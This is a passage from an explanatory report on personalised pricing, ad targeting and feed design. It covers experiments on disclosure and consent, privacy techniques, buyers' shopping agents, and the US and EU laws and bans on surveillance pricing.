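Meta's figures don't isolate the harm from ad targeting either. Reuters reports that in May 2025 Meta's safety staff linked a third of successful US scams to its platforms. That third includes scams without ads, such as fake classified listings, romance frauds and messages from hacked accounts, which staff estimated at 22 billion attempts a day. It also includes people who would have fallen for a scam ad shown to them at random.

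Meta could measure how much of the harm comes from personalisation. It has already tested how charging suspected fraudsters more affects scam reports. It could also stop using clicks on scam ads to choose ads for a random group of the people who had clicked on them, then compare how many scams that group and the others later reported. The comparison would miss victims who never report anything, but it would measure the harm from personalisation much more accurately than any of the leaked estimates.

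## Trials of disclosure, consent and redesigned systems

Companies could reduce some of these harms without any new law by telling people about personalisation, letting them refuse it, collecting less data or giving their software a different goal. Buyers can also use their own software to shop for them. These remedies act at different points between the activity log and the decision, so each can reduce only some of the harms.

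| Remedy | Harm it could reduce | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | Hidden influence, and personalised prices where buyers have alternatives | Pressure on people with no other option |
| Refusal and deletion | Targeting and pricing that use data from other companies | Predictions from a seller's own sales records |
| Private computation | Leaks, fraud and profiling by outsiders | Use of the prediction by whoever runs the software |
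| A different goal for the software | Unintended targeting and compulsive use | Deliberate targeting |
| Re-ranking for variety | Filter bubbles | Personalised prices |
| Editable profiles | Mistaken or outdated predictions | Accurate predictions used against the person |
| Buyers' agents | High prices that depend on buyers not comparing | Clues about what the buyer would pay |

### Telling shoppers about the price

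Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed two samples of about 1,200 Dutch adults each for *Does everyone have a price?* (2019), and a vast majority found online price discrimination unfair and wanted it banned. The same researchers report in their chapter *Personalised Pricing* (2021) that most consumers also think shops should tell customers when they use it.

*Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing* (Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, commissioned by the OECD, on whether such notices work. In the experiment, 210 adults in Dublin and 210 in Santiago shopped in a simulated online store, with some real purchases. They could buy equivalent items from two retailers in separate browser tabs, and one retailer applied "personalised" increases or discounts to some items. A third saw no notice. Another third saw repeated notices that the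 retailer had used their personal data to calculate prices, and the rest also read that their prices might be higher or lower than other people's.

Between 6% and 38% of the Dublin participants recalled a notice, depending on its wording and on how strictly the researchers counted recall. In Santiago, 4% to 15% did. Most people never realised that prices were personalised, and the notices did not change what they bought. When the personalising retailer raised its prices, participants paid on average 2% more than if they had bought from the other tab. With about 70 people per group in each city and so little overpayment to prevent, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. It gives stronger evidence that people overlook notices than that notices have no benefit. The OECD's own summary also reports only limited effects on whether people could identify and understand personalised pricing.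 Still, two-thirds of participants in Dublin and just over half in Santiago thought it should not be allowed.

Van Boom, van der Rest and colleagues (2020) found in *Consumers Beware* that people were more willing to buy when the notice appealed to their self-interest. A shop that writes its own notice could therefore turn it into a sales pitch, for instance by telling shoppers that it used their data to find them a good deal.

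New York has required a notice about algorithmic pricing since November 2025, but the public evidence consists mostly of sightings of the notice at companies such as DoorDash and Uber, not tests of how shoppers react. In *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law*, Nguyen (2025), a former chief technologist at the FTC, notes that shoppers cannot learn from the notice whether their price was raised or lowered. Nguyen suggests that companies could also be required to disclose which data they used and the range and average of their prices over the past six months. TechSpot reports that Uber displays the notice but says it considers only geography and current demand when it sets prices. If this is true, Uber passengers see the same warning as shoppers whose purchase history raised their price.

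A notice would be more useful if it included a comparison. If the pharmacy told Mara that most customers had paid $30 for the thermometer it was offering her at $36, she would know to look elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Price is Right* (2026) recommends that businesses measure personalised discounts from real "baseline" prices, which would rule out the varying crossed-out prices in the Instacart audit. Leon, who has no time to look elsewhere, would gain little from even the clearest notice.

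### Refusing, deleting and pretending

In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) tested whether people use control over their data to get better prices. In each of up to four rounds, participants received $10 and could spend part of it on a $10 Walmart gift card, which they valued at $5.10 on average. The card cost $7 in the first round. Buying it raised the next price by $1, and declining it lowered the next price by $1. Participants did not know how many rounds there would be until the last one began. One in ten received the outcome of a randomly chosen round as a bonus.

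Some participants could also stop the algorithm from using a choice, either before making it (like refusing cookies) or afterwards (like deleting a record). If they did, the next price stayed the same. Suppose someone would pay up to $9 for the card, the price is $7 and one more round will follow.

| Choice now | Gain now | Next price | Gain if they buy next time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and leave the record | $2 | $8 | $1 | $3 |
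| Decline and leave the record | $0 | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Buy and delete the record | $2 | $7 | $2 | $4 |

The 1,207 people in the final sample learned to bargain. In the second round, 45% of those who knew the round was their last bought the card, compared with about 29% of those who expected to continue. Among people who also read a notice that their choices could affect later prices, the figure was 25%. Porat concludes that the notice strengthened bargaining, but the four-point difference could be due to chance. Most of the fall in purchases came from people who had seen the price change once and expected it to change again.

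It is less clear that bargaining lowered prices. In the second round, 55% of the people in the notice group who were offered a card at or below their own valuation turned it down. Yet in the fourth round the average price was $6.00 in the four-round group with no notice, $5.90 in the notice group, $5.70 for people who could refuse collection and $5.90 for those who could delete records. The differences from the no-notice group are all small enough to be chance.

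People with control over their data allowed the algorithm to use about 80% of their choices. This was often sensible, because a record of declining to buy lowered the price. The same person was about 14 percentage points less likely to allow the use of their choice in a round when they bought the card. This difference was clear when people could delete the data after the purchase, but it could have been chance when they could refuse its use beforehand.

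Porat made these rights unusually easy to use. Participants could not skip the notice, 96% answered a question about it correctly, and refusing was free. Porat also excluded the 24% who had failed an earlier comprehension test, although people who struggle with such instructions may need protection most. The algorithm followed a fixed rule, but a seller that expected people to delete their purchase records could treat every missing record as a purchase and charge $8 next time, which would cut the $4 in the table to $3.

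People can also supply false data. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants who knew that a statistical model would set their price changed their answers to a survey about themselves. This worked better when the survey and the product had similar contexts, probably because it is easier to guess that an expensive taste in wine will raise the price of wine than that a liking for documentaries will raise the price of a DVD subscription.

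Outside the laboratory, few people know enough to bargain like this. In a 2023 survey by Joseph Turow and others at the University of Pennsylvania, 77% of about 2,000 American adults correctly answered no more than nine of 17 true-or-false questions about how companies use data. Guessing would give an average of eight or nine. A 2005 survey by Turow's group found that 64% of American internet users did not know that an online shop could legally charge different people different prices at the same time of day. Ticking a consent box is weak evidence of what people want if they do not know what they are agreeing to.

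### Apple's tracking prompt

The largest trial of consent began on 26 April 2021, when Apple started requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could read a random identifier supplied by the phone, which companies could use to match their records of the same person. If a user refuses, the app cannot read the identifier, as *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) explains.

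The change reversed the default, so iPhone users must now agree before they are tracked. By March 2022 only 17% had agreed, according to a study cited in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023). Bian and colleagues used the change to test whether less tracking means less fraud. Android phones had no such prompt, so they compared US postcode areas with many iPhones to areas with few, before and after the prompt appeared on iPhones. Where the iPhone share was ten percentage points higher, complaints to the federal consumer-finance agency fell by an additional 6.1%.

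Several details support the explanation that fraudsters had less data. Complaints about problems that depend on stolen information, such as identity theft and account takeovers, fell, while complaints about mortgages and student loans barely changed. Prices for stolen mobile and financial data rose on illicit markets. The researchers also found that after Congress repealed privacy rules for internet providers in 2017, fraud rose in areas whose providers handled data poorly.

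Bian and colleagues provide the best evidence here that limiting data prevents losses, although they compared areas, not individuals, and areas with many iPhones may differ in other ways. They roughly estimate a saving of $274 million a year, about 2% of the $12.5 billion in fraud losses that Americans reported in 2024. They measured fraud, so their results do not show whether the prompt also reduced manipulation or personalised pricing by legitimate businesses.

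The prompt also hurt small sellers. Click rates on the Meta ads it affected most fell by 37%, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*. Online shops that had depended heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to shops that had not, depending on the method, and smaller firms bore most of the loss. App makers seem to have coped better. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, found that the number of apps soon recovered from an initial drop and that users' engagement and ratings barely changed. The results are compatible, because a shop that loses its best way of finding customers can fail without any app disappearing.

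The prompt does not cover what a company learns within its own service. Mara's pharmacy could still use her searches and purchases, and Sky Betting and Gaming built its profile of RTM mainly from his bets. Large platforms therefore lose less than businesses that rely on data from elsewhere. *Goodbye Tracking?* cites critics who say that Apple's own tracking may fall outside Apple's definition of tracking.

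Since December 2020, Apple has also required privacy labels that list the data an app collects. *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) used the labels' gradual introduction to study their effect on downloads and revenue. Tang said in UNSW BusinessThink's *How mobile app data privacy concerns impact firm performance* that the effect on demand was stronger for more invasive apps. Labels may work better than price notices because they appear while people are still choosing an app.

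### Collecting less and predicting in private

Data minimisation means collecting only what a stated purpose requires and deleting it when that purpose ends. A pharmacy needs Mara's address to deliver a thermometer, but not a record of her mouse movements. Tang says most data items on Apple's labels serve purposes an app could function without, such as advertising.

How much this weakens predictions depends on which data are removed. Shiller estimated that browsing histories were worth far more than demographic details to a seller that personalises prices, so blocking access to them would remove most of the seller's gain. The Snapchat study suggests that deleting old records would have less effect. Removing some details can even backfire, as some of the simulated rules at ZipRecruiter did.

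Another approach is on-device prediction, in which the model runs on the person's phone and the activity log never leaves it. Google tried this in its Chrome browser with Topics, which inferred a few broad interests from recent browsing, left out sensitive categories and passed the interests to advertisers. In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire Topics because few companies had adopted it.

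Sometimes a company needs totals from many people. Differential privacy lets it calculate these while limiting what anyone can learn about one person. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one person's record hardly affects the result. Suppose each phone knows whether its owner has a gambling problem, and reports the truth with probability ¾ and the opposite with probability ¼. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone with the problem as from someone without it, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ and $\varepsilon \approx 1.1$. If 2% of users have the problem, 26% of phones will report "yes":

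$$0.75 \times 0.02 + 0.25 \times 0.98 = 0.26$$

The company knows the error rate, so it can calculate from the 26% of phones that reported "yes" that about 2% of users have a gambling problem. But only about 6% of the people whose phones reported "yes" have one. This protects individuals but makes the company's estimate less accurate. With 10,000 users, the estimate of 2% would typically be off by almost a percentage point, and the error would be larger for a firm with fewer users.

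These privacy methods prevent leaks, but they don't stop someone from using a prediction against the person it describes. Differential privacy protects the people whose records trained a model, but doesn't limit how a company uses the model on others. A pharmacy could learn from thousands of protected records that people who search for thermometers at two in the morning rarely compare prices, and then charge Mara $36. Her own record would have made almost no difference to the model. On-device prediction doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation either. Leon's phone could work out that his rent is due and show him a loan ad from a stored set without telling the lender anything. If he took the loan, he would pay the same $45 fee.

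### Giving the software a different goal

A recommender system trained on clicks favours whatever people click, including things they later regret. It can instead be trained on whether people are still satisfied afterwards, using surveys, returned goods, refunds or cancelled subscriptions. Suppose a cliffhanger clip has a 30% chance of a click, and 20% of its viewers are glad the next day that they watched it. A cooking lesson has a 20% chance of a click, and 70% of its viewers are glad. Ranking by clicks puts the clip first, while multiplying the two figures puts the lesson first, with 0.14 against 0.06, and the platform gets a third fewer clicks on that slot.

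Satisfaction is harder to measure than clicks, because few people answer surveys and a model has to guess for everyone else. Reported satisfaction can also be manipulated, as the booking model of Williams and colleagues and the well-rated advisers in the Sabour experiment showed. Later measures are harder to manipulate. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a survey would have to come after a bad product had lost its initial appeal, which might take months. Waiting leaves the seller with less data and slows its learning, so a commercial platform has little reason to wait unless its customers would otherwise leave.

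A company can also forbid its software from inferring sensitive facts, such as whether someone is pregnant or addicted. Even if the company deletes the label, other signals can stand in for it, as clicks did at the invented betting site. A better test of the ban is to ask volunteers about their circumstances and check whether those with a gambling problem receive more offers than others. A complete ban would also prevent a betting site from identifying customers who need help. The site could instead keep the estimate for its safety staff and block its marketing software from using it, but outsiders would struggle to verify that separation.

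### Re-ranking for variety

A simple remedy for a narrow feed is to reorder the recommendations after the system has scored them. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a widely used method for search results in 1998, called maximal marginal relevance. The software puts the most relevant item first, then fills each later place with the item $i$ that has the highest

$$\lambda\, \text{Rel}(i) - (1-\lambda) \max_{j \in S} \text{Sim}(i,j)$$

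Here $\text{Rel}(i)$ is the predicted relevance of item $i$, $S$ is the set of items already chosen, and $\text{Sim}(i,j)$ is how similar items $i$ and $j$ are. With $\lambda = 1$, only relevance counts. Lower values of $\lambda$ penalise an item more for resembling one already chosen.

Suppose Mara's system has three items to rank. Thermometer A has the highest relevance, 0.90, and comes first. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the candidates for second place score as follows:

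| Item | Relevance | Similarity to thermometer A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.595 − 0.285 = 0.31 |
| Crime novel | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.420 − 0.015 = 0.41 |

The novel takes second place, as it would for any $\lambda$ below about 0.78. This lowers the total predicted relevance of the top two items from 1.75 to 1.50.

This works only if the system has already detected that Mara likes crime novels. If a month of baby products had lowered its estimate for the novel to 0.40, the novel would score only 0.27 and thermometer B would come second. A system must sometimes show items it predicts people will ignore in order to find interests it has missed, much as the Chinese video app discovered a taste for celebrity videos by accident.

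Variety can also help in the FTC's hypothetical case of the new parent whose first page fills with expensive thermometers. If the designers treated thermometers with close prices as similar, re-ranking would bring a cheaper one onto the page.

In the experiments on real feeds, neither added variety nor a switch to chronological order changed political attitudes much. Variety may also reduce use of a company's service, since the podcast shelf that narrowed the range of what Spotify users listened to also increased how much they listened.

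### Profiles that people can read and edit

Most platforms store their inferences about a person as numbers that nobody could usefully read. Liu and colleagues propose at least partly replacing these hidden profiles with an "intent layer" that the user controls. It would hold temporary goals and limits as well as lasting preferences. Mara, for example, could let "new parent" expire after three months, add crime novels, and forbid any use of the profile for pricing.

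Each format has a drawback. Plain language is easy to read but hard for software to apply consistently, tags are clear but too crude to capture exceptions, and lists of numbers work well for matching but people cannot correct them. Liu and colleagues suggest combining all three and marking which entries the user stated and which the system inferred. They argue for this design but do not test it on users.

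Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to correct false inferences, but the adjustable news recommender did not reliably give its users more variety. Editing is least useful when the inference is true. Leon cannot correct an accurate inference that he is short of money, but a limit on who may use that inference would help him.

A person's instructions can also conflict. Someone with a gambling problem might block betting ads on a Sunday morning and try to restore them on a Friday night. Liu and colleagues ask which version of the user a system should serve. One practical answer is to make blocking take effect at once and unblocking take a week.

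A profile in plain language is also easier for others to exploit. It may combine health, work and family details that no single platform held before, and a lender or shop could offer a discount to anyone who shares it. People who refused would seem to be hiding something. Liu and colleagues therefore want to let users share only parts of a profile, limit how it is used and withdraw access later.

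### Agents that shop for the buyer

An AI agent that works for the buyer could compare prices across dozens of shops and ignore countdown clocks. This would help most where sellers profit because looking elsewhere takes effort. An agent with access to Leon's account could have applied to the credit union in time.

To shop well, however, the agent needs information about its user, and its behaviour can reveal that information. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones for invented consumers whose maximum budgets ranged from $50 to $500. In half of the 720 runs, the agent received a description of the consumer with no dollar figure, such as a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable premium product. In the other half, it received only the maximum budget and a strict instruction to keep it secret. The agent then talked to a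 seller's agent for up to four turns, and another model read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

| What the agent knew | Rise in the estimate for each extra $100 the buyer would pay | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the buyer | $100 | $48 |
| A secret budget | $21 | $92 |

The agent revealed the buyer's budget by shopping as that buyer would. For example, an agent acting for a student hesitates over a $40 difference, and one acting for a consultant asks about comfort on flights. Removing every mention of job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations barely helped the buyers, since the estimate still rose by $93 for each extra $100. A rule against stating a budget would not prevent this, because no single sentence reveals the budget.

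The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular budget, so budgets would probably be harder to infer from real people's requests. The experiment also measured how well a seller could estimate the buyer's limit, not whether anyone paid more. Still, the comparison suggests that shoppers could take the precaution of giving the agent a price limit and a list of features instead of personal details, though it would then choose a little less well. Alavi and Nozari propose broader changes that would also give up some personalisation for privacy, such as a go-between that conceals who is buying or a system that rotates the profiles agents use.

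Alavi and Nozari cite other studies in which buyers' agents overspent in negotiations or showed systematic biases in what they bought. An agent could screen a seller's messages with detectors like those of Jiang and colleagues, but these miss many manipulative replies. The buyer also needs to know who supplies the agent, because whatever a shopper tells a shop's own agent about herself goes directly to the seller.

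## Laws on personalised prices, targeting and feeds

A law can put the burden on the seller, whereas notices, refusals and shopping agents all depend on the shopper to act. New York has required sellers to label personalised prices since November 2025, and several states and cities passed bans on some of those prices in 2026. The European Union also requires a label and has separate rules for ads, feeds and manipulative AI.

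### New York's label

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires businesses that use an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set the price they show that consumer to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or device, so a cookie with no name attached counts. *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists exceptions including insurers, some financial institutions, discounts for existing subscribers, and cab fares that use location only to work out distance and time.

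Under the law, the state attorney general must send a business a letter with a deadline for fixing the problem before a court can fine the business. If the violation continues after the deadline, the court can impose a fine of up to $1,000 per violation. The attorney general does not have to prove that any shopper lost money.

The National Retail Federation (2025), a trade association for shops, sued in July 2025. It argued that the law rested on "a speculative fear" that retailers use sensitive data to overcharge people, and that the label would make its members repeat a misleading government opinion. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as people from having to say things they disagree with.

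American courts apply a strict test to laws that restrict what a seller may say and a more lenient one to laws that only require the seller to state plain facts. Judge Jed Rakoff applied the more lenient test and dismissed the case in October 2025. He reasoned that the label is accurate whenever the law requires it, because a shop has to display it only if it used personal data. The retailers said customers would take the label as a warning of danger. Rakoff called this speculation and added that shops remain free to explain why they think their pricing is good for customers. Shoppers in the Dublin and Santiago experiment mostly overlooked such notices, which gives little support to the retailers' fears or the state's hopes.

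The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York (MLex, *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling*, 2025). The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the state.

### State and city bans

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey had bans on surveillance pricing by November 2026, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. The bans are narrow. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), describes Maryland's as a ban on "dynamic pricing" by food retailers and delivery services, although dynamic pricing need not use personal data. Connecticut passed a similar ban and requires businesses to disclose personalised pricing. On 23 July, New Jersey's governor signed a ban aimed at grocery prices, as ABC7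 New York reported in *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026).

New York's legislature passed a much broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it, and she was still deciding on 19 November (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). Smalley reports that advocates worry she could sign the bill but weaken its wording.

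| Place | What the law does | Sellers covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State, 2025 law | Requires a label | Most, except insurers and some lenders | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Bans | Food retailers and delivery services | Passed in 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans, and requires disclosure | Ban similar to Maryland's | Passed in 2026 |
| New Jersey | Bans | Aimed at groceries | Signed in July 2026 |
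| Seattle | Bans | Not limited to food | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Bans, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Retailers and other businesses | Council passed it 44–5 on 12 November 2026 |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Bans, with fines of up to $5,000, then $20,000 | Most, except insurers and credit priced on creditworthiness | Awaiting the governor |

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would stop businesses from using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. Businesses also could not advertise such prices, or collect or share personal data to make them possible. The ban would take effect 180 days after the bill became law.

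Much of the bill deals with discounts. A business could still base a discount on personal data, but only on the kinds the bill lists. Suppose the pharmacy wants to give Tom, the half-interested shopper, $4 off a $30 thermometer.

| Reason for Tom's discount | Would the bill allow it? |
|---|---|
| He joined the loyalty scheme, and every member gets $4 off | Yes |
| He told the pharmacy he is a teacher, and every teacher gets $4 off | Yes |
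| He has bought nothing there for six months, and the pharmacy discloses that such customers get $4 off | Yes |
| Software guessed from his browsing that he is a teacher | No |
| His browsing suggests that he will buy only with a coupon | No |

The pharmacy would have to offer the discount to everyone who met the disclosed conditions. It would also have to measure the $4 from a "reference price" that it had openly offered to the public for a substantial and recent period.

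### What the FTC can do without a ban

The FTC acknowledges in its proposed policy statement of 19 August 2026 that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit personalised pricing in general. It can act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive and unfair practices, so most of its reasoning concerns what sellers tell people rather than the prices they charge.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects her decision. The FTC reasons that people expect a price on a shelf or web page to be the same for everyone who sees it at the same time, except for insurance and credit, where the price depends on the person's risk. A shop that personalises an ordinary price without telling customers therefore misleads them, and they might otherwise have gone to another shop.

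A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A higher price can be an injury, and consumers can't avoid one that depends on data they don't know about. The FTC says that personalised pricing could deliver its benefits without being secret. The agency therefore doesn't have to settle whether personalised pricing is good for shoppers, which economists can't settle either. It only has to show that the secrecy doesn't benefit them.

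The FTC would want a seller to disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for personalising it and the type of data used. New York's label fully covers only the first of these, so a shop that obeyed New York's law could still fall short of the federal standard. Calling a price "specially selected" would not meet that standard, but a seller could comply by explaining that it had estimated the customer's willingness to pay from her past purchases with the same account.

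The statement's examples of prices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure include:

- a food-delivery company that charges more to people who seem unable to leave home
- a grocery chain that charges more for milk when several children live in the household
- a hotel that charges more to someone travelling to a funeral
- a ride-hailing company that charges more to a passenger who has no rival's app, or who seems to have a medical emergency
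- a shop that charges recent victims of crime more for security cameras.

Most of these examples involve exploitation, but the proposed remedy is disclosure. A passenger with chest pains will still pay after reading an honest notice. The FTC declines for now to say whether any such price would be unfair if the seller disclosed it fully. The statement would not be binding, and the agency would still have to prove in each case that a seller had broken an existing law.

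On 9 September the House Oversight Committee (2026), which had been running its own inquiry since March, asked the FTC for a briefing on the proposal. In public comments later that month, advertising groups said the proposal "will create confusion and uncertainty" (MediaPost, *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says*, 2026). NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, wanted the FTC to withdraw it for lack of evidence of a widespread problem (MediaPost, *NetChoice To FTC*, 2026). Consumer advocates thought it too weak, as the title of Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) suggests.

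NetChoice's complaint has some force, because the FTC itself writes that the extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood". In its next public step, on 28 October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target according to Smalley, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The 2024 orders went to suppliers of pricing tools, but these went to businesses that deal with shoppers directly, so the answers could show what companies charge as well as what their software can do.

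### The European Union's rules

Since May 2022 the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell buyers before a sale if the price was personalised using automated decision-making. As with New York's label, the seller need not disclose which data it used or whether personalisation raised the price. Sellers need not give notice of prices that only follow market demand. The duty also exempts passenger transport, including air fares and cab rides, two of the markets the FTC is now investigating.

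The Digital Services Act covers targeting and feeds on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, that publish other people's posts or offers. Small companies are exempt from most of its duties. A platform may not use profiling to choose ads for users it is reasonably certain are children, or use profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, to choose ads for anyone. The rule on children would stop a platform from picking out a 14-year-old for an ad because she feels worthless, but it would not stop a bank from advertising to everybody on a Monday because it has learned that teenagers' confidence is low then. The Act also does not treat a shortage of money as sensitive data, so a platform could still choose Leon for a loan ad because his rent is due.

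Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. After the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company in October 2025 to make this option easier to find and to stop undoing users' choice on Facebook and Instagram. Judging by the X experiment, the option may do little to change people's politics.

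Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The bans apply whoever uses the system, but only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

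These bans do not require proof of intent, because the Act covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. They could therefore reach the invented betting site whose software came to target problem gamblers without anyone planning it. But the Act does not name addiction as a vulnerability, so a regulator would have to argue that it counts as a disability or a social situation. Leon's case fits the Act more closely. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans give the example of software that aims ads for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial difficulty. A regulator would still have to show that a $45 fee was likely to cause Leon significant harm, which is easier if he keeps extending the loan.

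The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, covering addictive design, deceptive interfaces and unfair personalisation. It finished a review of existing consumer law in 2024, asked the public for views in 2025, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

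### One higher price under each law

Suppose the online pharmacy charges Mara $36 for the thermometer and everyone else $30 because its software predicts that she has a new baby. Whether this is legal depends on where she lives.

| Law | Is the $36 price legal? |
|---|---|
| New York State's 2025 law | Yes, with the label |
| One Fair Price Act, if it takes effect | No, even with a label |
| New York City's ban, once in force | No |
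| Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey | Probably, since the bans centre on food; Connecticut also requires disclosure |
| FTC's proposed reading of Section 5 | Probably not, unless the pharmacy discloses the basis and the data |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Yes, with a notice |
| EU AI Act | Probably, since an extra $6 is unlikely to count as significant harm |

EU data-protection law might stop the pharmacy where the directive does not. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and the conditions are stricter for health data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. A prediction that Mara gave birth three weeks ago might therefore count as sensitive.

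If the seller raised the price of infant formula instead of a thermometer, the answer would change in the states with grocery bans, at least if the seller counted as a food retailer. The formula case also resembles the FTC's example of higher-priced milk.

The pharmacy could instead show everyone $36 and send a $6 coupon to all its customers except predicted new parents. The One Fair Price Act would still forbid this, because the pharmacy inferred who was a parent. The pharmacy could lawfully give new parents a discount if they identified themselves. It could perhaps also withhold the coupon from customers who had bought formula there, since that is purchase history, but it would have to publish the condition, which few shops would want to do.

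If the pharmacy charged everyone the same price for each thermometer but moved the expensive ones to the top of Mara's results, none of the American pricing laws would clearly apply. The One Fair Price Act concerns different prices "for the same goods or services", and every customer could still buy the cheap thermometer for the same amount. On a very large marketplace in the EU, Mara could switch to results that did not use her profile.

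### The arguments over bans

Opponents mainly argue that bans will deprive shoppers of discounts. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, began a six-figure campaign against the state and city measures in November 2026. Clark reports that the group claims the state bill's wording would prevent some discounts based on personal data. The office of Attorney General Letitia James, which helped write the bill, disputes this. The bill's text supports the Business Council's claim to a limited extent. Tom could still get $4 off as a lapsed customer, but not because his browsing showed that he was wavering.

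The states have started with groceries, the kind of market where the case for banning personalised prices is weakest in economic models, unless one chain has much better data than its rivals. Lawmakers may have other reasons for starting with food, since people cannot put off buying it and may care more about equal prices there.

The exemptions for loyalty schemes are open to the opposite criticism. Under the One Fair Price Act, the pharmacy could raise its public price to $36, keep it there for a while and give $10 off to disclosed groups of infrequent buyers. If Tom bought rarely and Mara often, they would pay $26 and $36, the same prices as under personalisation. Consumer Reports (2026), which supports the bill, would have preferred limits on profiling from purchase history. The scheme would still cost the pharmacy more than personalisation, because it would have to charge $36 to every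 customer outside the group and give $10 off to everyone in it. Mara could also read the conditions and shop elsewhere until she qualified.

A ban may be easier to defend on free-speech grounds than a required label, because it regulates prices rather than speech. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in a 2017 case about New York's rules on credit-card surcharges. Two other parts of the state bill are more open to challenge: the ban on advertising personalised prices and the limits on collecting and sharing data. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of prescription records for marketing. The Second Circuit has also ruled against a New York City law that would have made delivery apps share customer data with restaurants, according to Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says*. If a court removed one part of the state bill's ban,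 the rest would survive. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, sees another recent ruling by a federal court in New York as a sign that these laws still face a constitutional challenge.

The last dispute is about whether there is enough evidence to legislate. Smalley writes that grocery shops, ride-hailing companies and airlines are thought to make wide use of personal data in pricing, but that public evidence is limited. New York City's council relied partly on a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company, who said that its app charged passengers more when their phone batteries were low. Opponents say lawmakers should wait for better evidence. Supporters can answer that evidence is scarce because companies are secretive, and that waiting rewards those that hide their methods best. The nine companies' replies to the FTC may show which side is right, though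 the agency does not have to publish them.

Violations will also be difficult to prove once a ban is in force, because the attorney general, like outside auditors, will struggle to trace a price difference to personal data. Even a random price test is a borderline case. It uses no information about a shopper's habits, but the shop has to recognise her account to keep showing her the same price, and an account identifier is personal data under the bill. The attorney general could make rules to settle such questions. During negotiations, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let shoppers sue for themselves, so enforcement would depend on how many cases one office can investigate.

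The fines could make up for this if courts count violations one by one. Suppose the pharmacy overcharged 1,000 new parents by $6 each and made $6,000. If each sale were a separate violation, the maximum penalty under the One Fair Price Act would be $5,000 for the first and $20,000 for each of the other 999, or nearly $20 million. Overcharging would then be profitable only if the chance of getting caught were below about one in 3,300. If a court treated all the sales as one violation, the fine would be at most $5,000, less than the pharmacy had made, and the main deterrent would be the court's power to order refunds. Under the 2025 law, a pharmacy that had left out the label could keep the $6,000 and pay no fine, as long as it added the label by the deadline in the attorney general's letter.
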